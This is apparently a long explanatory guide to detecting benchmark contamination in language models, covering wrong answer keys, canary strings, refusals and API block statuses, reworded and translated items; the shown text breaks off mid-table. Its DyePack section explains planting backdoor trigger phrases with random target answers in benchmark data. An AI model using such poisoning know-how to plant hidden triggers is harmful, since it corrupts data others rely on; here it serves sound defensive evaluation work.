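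An auditor should therefore use only items whose official answer is definitely wrong, and exclude those where only the grading is faulty. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". Answering "4" there isn't evidence of contamination, because the answer is correct.

The origin of an error matters too. Some MMLU keys contain copying errors, where the source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C. The wrong answer then exists only in MMLU and its copies, so a model that reproduces it probably learned it there. If the source was wrong, the model could have learned the error from that textbook or website without seeing the benchmark.

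### When models agree against the key

In a preprint of December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 questions, and that answer differed from the official one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these. The official answer was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

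One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The official answer is that both fall. All 12 models answered, correctly, that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP doesn't change because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

These results don't establish whether current models recall MMLU's wrong keys. Yue and Vance selected the 69 questions because every model disagreed with the key, so the number of matches had to be zero. This excluded any question on which a model gave a wrong answer it had memorized from the key.

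The preprint's comparison with MMLU-Redux gives a little more evidence about recall. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and all 12 models gave the same answer against the key on only 34 of them. No model can therefore have matched more than the other 51 wrong keys, or 60%. The actual share could be far lower, since the models may have disagreed on those 51 for reasons other than recalling the key, and the news report doesn't include how often each one chose the official answer.

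A model that saw a wrong answer key in training may still answer correctly if it can work out the right answer. Few matches with the wrong key are therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, especially if it reasons at length before answering.

### Building a list of wrong keys

The selection problem in the preprint also affects an audit. If an auditor looks for wrong keys among the questions the audited model "gets wrong", the list will exclude every wrong key the model recalled. The auditor therefore has to choose items without looking at that model's answers. Choosing items where other models disagree with the key is safer but still biased, since those models may have memorized the same keys.

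*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a better procedure, applied to medical exam questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions in shuffled order without seeing any model's answers. It answered each question itself, then flagged the official answer if it judged that answer faulty. A second reviewer was told to defend the official answer, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected that answer. Of 136 initial flags, 125 survived.

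Most flagged questions would still be useless for a recall test. The largest group under review was 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. The reviewers upheld 60 flags in that group, but found only four official answers that were wrong and two that were outdated. They classed the other 54 questions as ambiguous or as having an equally good alternative answer, and a model can match the official answer to such a question through skill or a reasonable guess. A benchmark may therefore need thousands of questions to yield a few dozen wrong official answers that are usable in a recall test.

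### Counting the matches

Suppose an auditor finds 60 four-option questions with wrong keys. The audited model answers about 90% of comparable sound questions correctly, so the auditor expects it to make mistakes on about 6 of the 60. If each mistake is equally likely to fall on any of the three wrong options, one of which is the official answer, the expected number of matches is

60 × 0.10 × 1/3 = 2

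The model actually matches 15. If each question had an independent 1-in-30 chance of a match, the probability of 15 or more would be

P(X ≥ 15) = sum over k from 15 to 60 of C(60, k) × (1/30)^k × (29/30)^(60−k) ≈ 9 × 10^−10

or about one in a billion.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. Many official answers are wrong because their writers made a plausible mistake, such as thinking that imports reduce GDP. A model that has read the same mistake in textbooks and forums may repeat it without having seen the benchmark.

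*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) shows how common shared mistakes are. Eight models answered questions from three medical benchmarks and all gave the same answer on 55% to 59% of them. Between 13.4% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark, the models were unanimous on 29% of questions and wrong in 79.0% of those cases. If the models had chosen independently among the wrong options, all eight would rarely have picked the same one. Faulty keys may have caused some correct answers to be counted as wrong, but they are unlikely to explain most of the 79%.

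Shared mistakes can make the result in the example unremarkable. Suppose 20 of the 60 wrong keys reflect a common misconception, and an unexposed model falls for each one half the time. The other 40 keys have the original 1-in-30 chance of a match. The expected number is now

20 × 1/2 + 40 × 1/30 ≈ 11.3

and the probability of 15 or more matches rises to about 10%. The auditor has the same 15 matches, but they are no longer good evidence of exposure.

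To separate the two explanations, the auditor can write a new question for each matched item that tests the same point. For the GDP question, this could be about a British family that buys a German car. A model that treats imports as lowering GDP should get both questions wrong. If it answers the new question correctly but gives the answer key's wrong answer to the old one, exposure is the better explanation. The auditor should also write new questions for some of the unmatched items, to check that the new versions are not simply easier.

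The copying slips provide another check. If the source gave B as the right answer and the benchmark lists C, the error didn't depend on anyone finding C plausible, so the 1-in-30 estimate is more reasonable for those items. If the matches are concentrated among misconceptions and absent among copying slips, they suggest shared mistakes rather than exposure to the answer key.

### Broken tasks and unexplained conventions

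In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden string, called the flag. If the exercise is broken, even a skilled model can't find the flag by breaking in. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a finding by the research organization Transluce that Claude 3.5 solved some broken tasks by producing memorized answers. The near-impossible SWE-bench tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are similar evidence, though a model could guess a function name much more easily than a flag.

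A model's reasoning can also contain details that were not in its prompt. In ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The grids have ten colours, which language models receive as digits. ARC Prize (2025), the organization that runs the benchmark, found this line in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI assigns these colours to 3 and 6, but neither the benchmark nor any colours appeared in the prompt.

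Skill at puzzles doesn't reveal which colour belongs to which digit. If the model had assigned ten colours to ten digits at random, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting both of these right. It probably wasn't following another common convention either, since the standard numbering of colours in computer terminals makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

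This evidence concerns the benchmark's format, not its test items. A model could have learned the colours from ARC-AGI's public training tasks, which developers are free to use, or from articles about the benchmark. The official scores come from other tasks, which ARC Prize does not publish. In its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can still "overfit" a private test if the public tasks resemble it closely enough. They believe this is helping models solve ARC-AGI, but they can't say by how much, or whether developers did it on purpose. The colours therefore show that a model was exposed to ARC material, but not whether or how much this inflated its score.

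ARC Prize published only one such line and did not report how often such lines occur. An auditor can list a benchmark's arbitrary conventions in advance, such as label codes, field names and colour schemes, and count how often they appear in replies to prompts that don't contain them.

### Canary strings

Benchmarks contain errors and conventions by accident, but their creators can also plant arbitrary content on purpose. The simplest kind is a canary string, a long random code that they put in every file. Its main purpose is to prevent contamination by letting developers search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Testers can also check whether a model can produce the string. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has 16^32, or about 3 × 10^38, possible values, so a model that produces the right one has learned it from somewhere.

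The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* treats the string as a sign that Google likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

Reproducing BIG-bench's canary string shows only that a model trained on some text containing it, and much of that text has no test questions. People have quoted the string in blog posts about AI evaluation. Other benchmarks have included it within their own canary strings, so a model could have learned it from one of their files. Google's case is especially unclear because the company has chosen not to filter by canary strings and removes benchmark data by other methods, which could delete every test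 question and still leave the blog posts.

A canary match is more useful as a reason to test the benchmark items themselves. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays such a test on GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual chat training. The test covered 19 BIG-bench tasks, and the model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four, including simple arithmetic and the task based on ARC. This recall is much better evidence of exposure to benchmark material than a canary match, and it points to particular tasks.

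Before asking a model for a canary string, an auditor should turn off the model's web search and check how widely the string appears outside the benchmark's own files. If it appears only in those files, a match is strong evidence that the model trained on at least one of them. The auditor should leave the string out of published results, because every new copy makes later tests less informative. When a benchmark's canary extends one from an older benchmark, only a match on the added part is evidence that the model trained on the newer benchmark.

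A model that fails to produce the string may still have seen the questions, because someone may have copied them to another website without the string.

### DyePack

A marker is harder to lose if it is part of the questions. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, adapted an idea from bank security, where a packet of dye hidden among banknotes marks them if someone steals them. Their markers are backdoors, which are phrases that lead a model trained on them to give a particular response. The benchmark's creators prepare the markers as follows:

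1. Write several distinctive phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!"
2. For each phrase, draw one of the answer options at random. This is the phrase's target.
3. Add the phrase to a group of questions and give the target as the official answer, whether or not it is correct.
4. Shuffle these questions into the genuine ones and publish the whole set.

The tester finds the option that the model chooses most often across all the questions with a given phrase. If that option is the phrase's target, the marker counts as a match, even if the model does not choose the target every time.

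The random draw makes it possible to calculate the false positive rate exactly. An unexposed model may have strong habits, such as choosing A whenever it is unsure, but the creators drew the targets without regard to them. With ten options, each marker therefore has a one-in-ten chance of matching, and the draws are independent. For B markers and K options, the chance of at least τ matches is

P(at least τ) = sum over i from τ to B of C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B−i)

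With eight markers and ten options, the chance of at least seven matches is

8 × 0.1^7 × 0.9 + 0.1^8 = 7.3 × 10^−7

or 7.3 in 10 million. Other thresholds give these rates:

| Matches out of 8 | Chance for an unexposed model |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 57% |
| At least 2 | 19% |
| At least 3 | 3.8% |
| At least 4 | 0.50% |
| At least 5 | 0.043% |
| At least 6 | 0.0023% |
| At least 7 | 0.000073% |

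Because the randomness comes from the benchmark, this calculation avoids the objection that an outsider can't know how a model would have behaved without the text in its training data.

The DyePack paper tested its method by fine-tuning five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, after replacing a tenth of the questions with marked ones. After one pass through the data, four models matched all eight markers and the fifth matched seven. Before this training, none had matched more than one marker. With only one marker in use, two of the five models matched it by chance before any exposure, so a benchmark needs several.

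They also adapted the method to Alpaca, a set of instructions with free-form answers, by using the opening of the reply as the target, such as "I love questions like this!" Four models matched all eight markers after training, but Llama 2 matched only four. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.50% for that result (the paper prints 5.02%), so it would still be fairly strong evidence.

These trials are better evidence about false positives than about missed cases. The false positive rate follows from the random draw and should hold for any model. The detection rate depends on how well the model learns the markers, and all five models had just been fine-tuned on them. The researchers also tried mixing the test set with a much larger dataset, but a model trained on the benchmark only once, early in pretraining, might learn the questions without learning the markers.

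The marked questions also distort scores. If a tenth of the official answers are random, a good model will score too low on the whole file. The creators can tell evaluators which questions to leave out, but a developer who obtains that list can remove the marked questions from the training data. The creators could avoid this by doing the scoring themselves. They should also be able to prove that they fixed the targets before release, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. Otherwise, a developer could accuse them of choosing the targets to fit its model.

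### Publishing one of several valid answers

Ishida and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that needs no wrong answers. The benchmark's creators write questions with several valid answers and publish only one answer to each, chosen at random. For example, a question could ask for a prime number between 20 and 30. Both 23 and 29 are right, and a coin toss decides which becomes the official answer.

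If every question has two valid answers and a coin toss decides which one is published as correct, an unexposed model's expected score is at most 50%, however capable it is. Always answering 23 rather than 29, for example, doesn't raise the expected score, because the published choice was random. A score well above 50% suggests that the model has learned the published choices.

Suppose a model scores 60% on 500 such questions, which is 300 matches. A perfect but unexposed model would expect 250, with a standard deviation of

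√(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 11.2

The result is about 4.5 standard deviations above the ceiling. The exact binomial probability of 300 or more matches is about 4.5 in a million, and it would be lower for a model that makes mistakes.

The score also gives a rough minimum for the number of published answers that the model recalled. If it recalled a share r and answered the rest perfectly, its expected score would be

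r + (1 − r) / 2

This equals 60% when r is 20%, or 100 questions. If the model gives a valid answer to only 80% of the questions it doesn't recall, r has to be about 33% to reach the same 60%.

A weaker model can be heavily exposed without reaching the ceiling. Suppose a model gives a valid answer to 350 of the 500 questions and matches the published one on 210. Its score of 42% looks unremarkable, but an unexposed model with 350 valid answers would match the published one about 175 times, and the probability of 210 or more matches is about 1 in 9,000. The creators should therefore keep the full list of valid answers, so that they can count matches among a model's valid answers as well as check its overall score. The test on valid answers has the same false positive rate for strong and weak models.

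Halving the maximum score makes the published results harder to read. An unexposed model that knows every answer will usually score between about 46% and 54%, so small differences between strong models may be due to the coin tosses. Creators who hold the full list can separately report accuracy on all valid answers. They also have to make sure that the answers are equally valid. If graders or readers would consider one clearly better, they should not publish it more often than the other.

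### What can remove a marker

All these markers have to be in the benchmark before a model trains on it. DyePack states that its method cannot be applied to benchmarks already released without it. Adding markers to a new edition of MMLU would not help much, because the old, unmarked copies would still be online, and a model that learned from those would pass the marker test. For most current benchmarks, an auditor is limited to the errors and conventions they already contain.

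A developer can also remove markers, deliberately or by accident. Deleting every document that contains a canary string removes the questions too, as the benchmark's creators intended, but a filter that deletes only the string, or a repeated DyePack phrase, leaves the questions in place. The DyePack paper acknowledges that defences against backdoors may defeat its method, but argues that the extra work would discourage some developers from training on the test set.

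Rewording is a more likely cause of accidental loss. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, forums and derived datasets, and that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, can strip out changes planted in it. They are discussing changes designed to stop models from learning a text, but paraphrasing could also remove a trigger phrase.

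A randomly chosen valid answer should survive a paraphrase of its question, because it is part of the content. If a developer keeps the questions but has another model write new answers, that would remove the chosen answer, replace DyePack's targets, and correct many of the wrong keys. The model under audit would still train on every question in the benchmark.

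## Reading refusals, blocked output and denials

An auditor who asks a model to complete 100 benchmark items may get back some replies with nothing to score, such as refusals, empty messages, claims not to know the item and comments about the text. A script that only checks for matching words will record these as failed completions, which can make a heavily exposed model appear uncontaminated. Treating every refusal as a sign of exposure would be equally wrong, because models also refuse requests for text they have never seen.

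### Four kinds of missing answer

| What happened | What the log shows | If the model saw the item in training | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined to reproduce the text | A complete reply that mentions copyright, policy or length | It might have been able to recite the item | The wording of the request was enough to prompt a refusal |
| The provider's filter blocked the output | An empty or cut-off reply, often with a special status | The model may have begun to recite the item | The filter reacted to the topic or to a stock phrase |
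| The model said it did not know the item | A complete reply that denies knowledge | It could not retrieve the wording, or gave a standard denial | The denial is accurate |
| The model replied conversationally | A comment or summary instead of the missing text | The prompt did not test recall | The prompt did not test recall |

The auditor should record refusals, blocked output and denials separately. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024), a study of how models handle copyrighted text, used a language model to label refusals and compared its labels with human ones. An auditor can do the same, as long as the labeller isn't told which items are controls.

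When a model doesn't reproduce a text, it can be hard to tell whether it is unable to or is withholding it. In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) asked models to quote from 20 copyrighted books and 20 in the public domain. A model that quotes little from either group may be bad at reproducing text, but one that quotes only the public-domain books is probably withholding the copyrighted text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the models that best distinguished between the two groups. An auditor can add a few famous public-domain passages to a completion test. If the model refuses those too, the refusals probably have more to do with the prompt than with the benchmark.

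The reason a model gives for refusing may be wrong. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT models sometimes declined to repeat Wikipedia text because of "its length and copyright policies", although Wikipedia's licences allow copying. Models also declined some texts for being too recent, but did not object to other recent texts. This is a problem for an auditor because control items are usually newer than the training cut-off, so the model may refuse them but not the benchmark items.

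A conversational reply means the test did not run. Most of the Claude replies were conversational in the audit by Lau and colleagues, who also warn that in instruction-based tests, a failure to follow the instructions can look like a lack of memorization.

### What the APIs report

Google's Gemini API reports why each reply ended. According to Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, the status `RECITATION` means the model stopped because its output "may be a recitation from a source". Blocks for safety or prohibited content have their own statuses, and the API reports blocked prompts and blocked replies in different fields.

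A `RECITATION` status suggests memorization more strongly than an ordinary refusal does, because it concerns text that the model was generating. But Google's description doesn't specify which sources count or how long a match has to be. The matched text could also come from the prompt, since a completion test supplies part of the item and the model may repeat it. In a forum thread, *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a user reported getting the status after asking for ordinary PHP code to work with a local database. This is one anecdote about an early Gemini model, but boilerplate code could easily match a source by accident.

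Anthropic's API has no equivalent status. *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier blocks a reply, the API returns a normal response with the stop reason `refusal`, so a script that checks only for errors will miss it. *Refusals and fallback* names categories such as cyber harm, biological harm and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but none covers copyrighted or recited text. If Claude declines in its own words to quote a passage, the reply should have the same stop reason as any other finished answer, so the auditor has to read it to detect the refusal.

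These classifiers can also affect the comparison with controls. Anthropic says legitimate life sciences and security work can trigger them, and it advises discarding any partial output from a blocked reply, which leaves the item with no usable answer. A biology benchmark may therefore lose more items than controls from another subject, whether or not the model has seen the benchmark.

Developers can also have the API send a blocked request to a different Claude model. An auditor should leave this option off, since the other model's answer is not evidence about the model being audited. Once a conversation has switched models, its later requests may go straight to the second model for about an hour. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, and the auditor should save that name with every reply.

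### Putting bounds on the match rate

Suppose an auditor sends 100 items. The model completes 12 exactly, gives a wrong completion for 58 and refuses 30. Among the answered items, the match rate is 12/70, or about 17%. The rate for all 100 depends on what the model would have written for the other 30:

lowest possible rate = 12 / 100 = 12%

highest possible rate = (12 + 30) / 100 = 42%

The 17% figure holds for the whole sample only if the model would have matched the refused items at the same rate as the answered ones. The auditor should therefore treat refusals as missing data and report the range of 12% to 42% alongside the 17%. That range applies only to these 100 items. If they are a random sample from a large benchmark, the range for the whole benchmark is about 6% to 52%, using 95% limits at each end.

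The type of missing answer can suggest which end of the range is more likely. If a recitation filter blocked most of the 30 replies, many of them may have been matches, and the true rate could be close to 42%. If the model refused requests for exact copying regardless of the text, 17% is a more reasonable estimate.

The same approach works for the comparison with controls. Suppose the model completes 2 of 100 control items, fails on 93 and refuses 5. Among the answered items, it completes 12 of 70 benchmark items and 2 of 95 controls, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0007. The least favourable assumption is that the model would have completed all five refused controls and none of the refused benchmark items. The counts are then 12 of 100 benchmark items and 7 of 100 controls, with a p-value of about 0.17. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the conclusion depends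 on the refused items. If the difference is still significant under this assumption, refusals can't explain it.

### When the refusal rate is evidence

In this example, the model refused 30 benchmark items but only 5 controls. If both groups were equally likely to draw refusals, a gap this large in that direction would occur by chance only about twice in a million audits. The model or its filter must be reacting to some difference between the groups, and the model may be recognizing the benchmark's text.

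But the difference could also come from the type of text. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), which tested models that read both images and text, found the lowest refusal rates for code documentation. A benchmark built from news articles might therefore draw more refusals than programming controls even if the model had seen neither. The task matters too, since most models in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* refused slightly more often when asked to repeat copyrighted content than when asked to extract, paraphrase or translate it. The auditor therefore needs controls of the same text type as the benchmark and identical prompts for both, including any mention of the benchmark's name.

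Even with good controls, a higher refusal rate is only indirect evidence of contamination. It suggests that the model or filter treats the benchmark differently, whereas output that matches the benchmark text shows what the model can reproduce.

### Filters that check the training data

A filter reveals much more about the training data if it blocks only text that the model trained on. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) analyses filters that compare each output with an index of the training data. If such a filter worked perfectly, any long run of words that got through would be absent from the training data. A passage's failure to appear is weaker evidence that the model trained on it, since the model may not have written it even without the filter.

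The researchers tested this reasoning on GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter of this kind. They sampled code added to the open-source project tqdm at different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could produce all the sampled code added after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had probably last collected training data in that month. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same training cutoff. The method made several mistakes on older code, and the filter seemed to look for approximate matches rather than exact ones.

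At the time, the researchers knew of no other widely used filter that covered a model's whole training set. A filter might instead check a list of copyrighted books or a search engine's index. Either can include texts that the model never trained on and leave out texts that it did. An auditor who doesn't know what the filter checks against can't treat a block as proof that the model trained on the text. If the filter also blocks material published after the training cut-off, it must be checking against more than the training data.

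### When a newer version stops answering

Refusals can make a newer version of a model look less contaminated than an older one. Golchin and Surdeanu gave two versions of GPT-4 the beginning of a review of the cartoon *Bromwell High* from the IMDB dataset. The June 2023 version completed the review exactly. The November 2023 version refused to continue the text on copyright grounds and offered a summary instead. Golchin and Surdeanu write that the newer version often declined such prompts and attribute this to new safety mechanisms, but they don't report a refusal rate.

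The newer version's refusal doesn't show that OpenAI had removed the review from its training data. An auditor who counted refusals as failed completions would find less contamination in November than in June, although the only known change was that the model refused to answer. The June result is still good evidence about the June version, and it gives some reason to suspect the November version too, since companies often reuse training data.

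The Data Contamination Quiz loses fewer items to refusals because a one-letter answer contains no copyrighted text. The November version could still pick out the review in the quiz. The model can also choose "none of the provided options" when it can't identify the right one, and the auditor can count those answers. But a correct letter is much weaker evidence of contamination than a long exact passage.

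A blank result can also have more than one cause. An earlier method was to ask ChatGPT to write out the first items of a dataset. Golchin and Surdeanu point out that this can fail because of a filter or because the request gives the model too little information.

### Asking the model directly

A model asked "Have you seen this test?" can only guess from what it has learned, because it has no list of its training documents to consult. Knowing about a test is also different from knowing its items. A model that learned MMLU's subjects and format from research papers might mislead the auditor by saying yes, even if it had never seen the questions. Another model might mislead the auditor by saying no because it trained on hundreds of MMLU questions from websites that never mention the name.

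The Data Contamination Quiz gives some evidence of how well models report what they don't know. Its instructions tell the model to choose option E if it doesn't know the dataset or the correct answer, and in the first round E is always correct because the original is absent. On MeetingBank and AuTexTification, which were too new for either model to have seen, Llama 2 never chose E, and GPT-3.5 chose it in 21% and 12% of cases, respectively. Yet Llama 2 chose E for 61% of the questions on WNLI, which had been public for years. An auditor who took these answers at face value would have concluded that Llama 2 knew the new datasets better than the old one. Position bias explains at least part of this pattern, and both models date from 2023.

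Even developers, who have training records, can get this wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic later corrected this to say that it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. A model that later learned about its own training from the original document could confidently repeat the mistake.

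An auditor who asks a model whether it has seen a benchmark should also ask about benchmarks released after its training cut-off and invented ones with plausible names. If the model claims to have seen 9 of 10 real benchmarks and 7 of 10 invented ones, its answers mostly show a tendency to say yes. If it claims to have seen 9 real ones and no invented ones, it can probably tell which names are real, but that isn't evidence that it has seen their items. To test that, the auditor has to ask for the items' content and score the answers as in any other completion test.

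### When the model names the benchmark

A model sometimes names a benchmark unprompted, for example by writing that a question looks like one from GPQA. The auditor should first check that the name doesn't appear in the system prompt, a file path or the question itself. If it doesn't, the mention is more informative than an answer to a direct question, because the auditor didn't suggest the name. But the model may only recognize the benchmark's style, without having seen that question before.

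The auditor can test these explanations with new questions in the same style. If the model names GPQA as the source of 40 of 100 GPQA questions and 38 of 100 new ones, it is probably responding to the style. If it names GPQA for 40 of the GPQA questions but only 3 of the new ones, it may recognize the specific questions, provided the new ones are close enough in style and difficulty. The auditor should also include questions from other science tests, in case the model attributes every hard science question to GPQA.

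Correctly giving the year, paper and number of an AIME problem is stronger evidence than recognizing it as a contest question, because AIME has two papers a year with 15 problems each. One correct answer could still be a guess, especially since later problems are usually harder and difficulty is therefore a clue to the number. If the model correctly identified many problems and rarely gave false identifications for new ones, that would be good evidence that it had seen the problems it identified.

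## Contamination that text-only tests miss

Text-only tests can miss that a model trained on a benchmark, even when the model answers every request in full. Most of these tests check for the benchmark's wording, so they work best when the model trained on exactly that wording many times.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an extreme case of this kind. The researchers prompted four open base models, which have no chat training, with a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other items from the same test sets, complete with their official answers. Its output included 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, and it reproduced a typo in one of those problems.

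Even here, the result depended on exact wording, because an item counted only if the output matched the whole question and the official answer. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, with more tests and its own reference solutions, but ERNIE's figure there was only 6.1%. The model had probably learned the older reference solutions, which did not count as matches. All four models scored 0% on MATH-500, but they could have scored 0% even after training on a reworded version of every problem.

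### Reworded items

A reworded question can keep everything that determines its answer. For one experiment, *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) rewrote every GSM8K test question but kept the numbers and final answers. A model that trains on such a question can learn the answer without seeing the original phrasing. A completion test can miss this contamination because it requires the model to reproduce a sentence it has never read. In a wording quiz, the model may even choose a variant over the original if the variant resembles the version in its training data.

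Contamination that text-only tests miss can still have a large effect on scores. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to GPT-4's level. ConStat's trials showed that comparing a model's benchmark scores with its scores on new items is more likely to reveal this inflation than comparing them with its scores on paraphrased items.

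A completion test that hides only numbers and invented names may still work if the rewording kept those details. The auditor would first need to try it on a model with known exposure.

One such model is Soofi S, which a German research consortium released in July 2026. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain that QA-base, one of the model's training datasets, was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the release, readers of the published dataset noticed that it also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, including GPQA Diamond, some in English and others machine-translated into German.

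The contamination came from a misleading label. GPQA has no training split, and its test questions appear on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face under the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test questions in the training data. The same error added items from TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks, but the consortium had not reported scores on those.

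The model's scores did not reveal the contamination. During a later phase of training that included QA-base, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data was added. HumanEval rose by 18.3 percentage points over the same phase and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0, so the 11-point gain on GPQA Diamond did not stand out. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium originally reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture. The published results can't show how much of that lead came from the test questions, because measuring it would take a second training run without them.

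The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores and published a corrected dataset. It now checks every split against a list drawn from the benchmarks' original publications, which should prevent the same mistake. It also screens its training data for word sequences from its benchmarks. This screening would probably have missed many of the reworded questions and nearly all of the German ones. Similar filters removed very few of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

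Droste and colleagues do not report a completion test or quiz on Soofi S, so the case doesn't prove that querying the model would have missed the contamination. The corrections did not include retraining the model, so an auditor can still run Soofi S to measure how well a text-only test detects reworded GPQA questions before using the test on a commercial model. The auditor would have to interpret a positive result carefully, because the original questions may also be in the model's 27 trillion tokens of training data.

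A related problem arises when a model has trained on the documents behind a benchmark but not on the test items themselves. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics benchmark based on published case reports, from which a model may already know the answers. A test for exposure to the items should find nothing, but the score may still reflect recall rather than the reasoning the benchmark was meant to measure.

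### Translated items

Translating test items removes almost all the wording they share with the originals. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on English training data plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of a benchmark's test items. They then tested the models on the original English items.

For MMLU, they also ran two detectors on the models that had seen Arabic items. One was a version of TS-Guessing, which needs only text. They shuffled the answer options, hid a wrong one and checked how often the model gave that option's original position. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The other was Min-K%++, a variant of Min-K% that needs token probabilities. The last two columns show the range over the three levels of exposure.

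| Model | English MMLU, no Arabic items | English MMLU, all Arabic items | TS-Guessing, original position | Min-K%++, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 0–2% | 0.40–0.44 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 21–26% | 0.33–0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 26–64% | 0.34–0.37 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 4–32% | 0.38–0.41 |

Only Llama gave a strong TS-Guessing signal, and its rate fell from 64% to 46% when the exposure doubled. Mistral gained the most on MMLU but almost never gave the original position. That is far below chance, so Mistral was probably not answering in the expected form, and the test may not have worked on it. The models also recovered very little of the hidden options' wording.

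Abbas and colleagues treat the below-chance Min-K%++ results as a failure to detect exposure. A steady AUC of 0.34 suggests that the two groups of items differed in some other way. Abbas and colleagues did not run the detector on the unexposed models, so it is unclear what the AUC would have been without exposure to the Arabic items.

The rise in MMLU scores is also hard to interpret. Models that saw more Arabic items had more training overall, and Abbas and colleagues held back no test items for comparison. Some of the gain could come from practice with multiple-choice questions. This is especially likely for Gemma, which began below the 25% expected from guessing. The pattern does agree with an earlier study they cite, in which Yao and colleagues found that exposure to translated items raised English scores and evaded standard detectors. On XQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, the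 effect varied between models, and Mistral's score fell sharply at full exposure.

Abbas and colleagues propose a text-only check for this kind of exposure, which asks each question in English, Arabic and French and counts how often the model gives the same answer all three times. A model guessing independently among four options would do so 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time, or about 6%. With exposure, the rate rose from 27% to 85% for Gemma and from 9% to as much as 80% for Qwen, but only from 24% to 31% for Mistral.

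Answers can agree between languages for reasons other than contamination, though. Gemma's answers agreed across languages on 85% of questions, but it scored only 28.4% on English MMLU, so most of the agreement must have been on wrong answers. This could happen if the model tended to choose the same letter. A capable model's answers would also agree often without any exposure to the benchmark. If it answered 90% of questions correctly in each language and its mistakes were independent, it would give the right answer in all three languages 0.9^3 ≈ 73% of the time. An auditor would have to compare the agreement rate with the rate on new questions of similar difficulty.

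If someone has published a translation of the benchmark, the auditor can also run a completion test in that language. The auditor can't do this for a developer's own machine translation, because there is no public text to compare with the model's output.

### Reasoning models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used supervised fine-tuning to train models on half of the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, with solutions that another reasoning model had written, and kept the other half for comparison.

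In the first experiment, the models then went through reinforcement learning on other problems. The table gives the average AUC over the six benchmarks before and after this training. "Loss" is the logarithm of perplexity, Max-K% averages the log probabilities of the most predictable tokens in a text, and LiRA compares the model's probabilities with those of a second model.

| Detector | Needs | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
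|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Text | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
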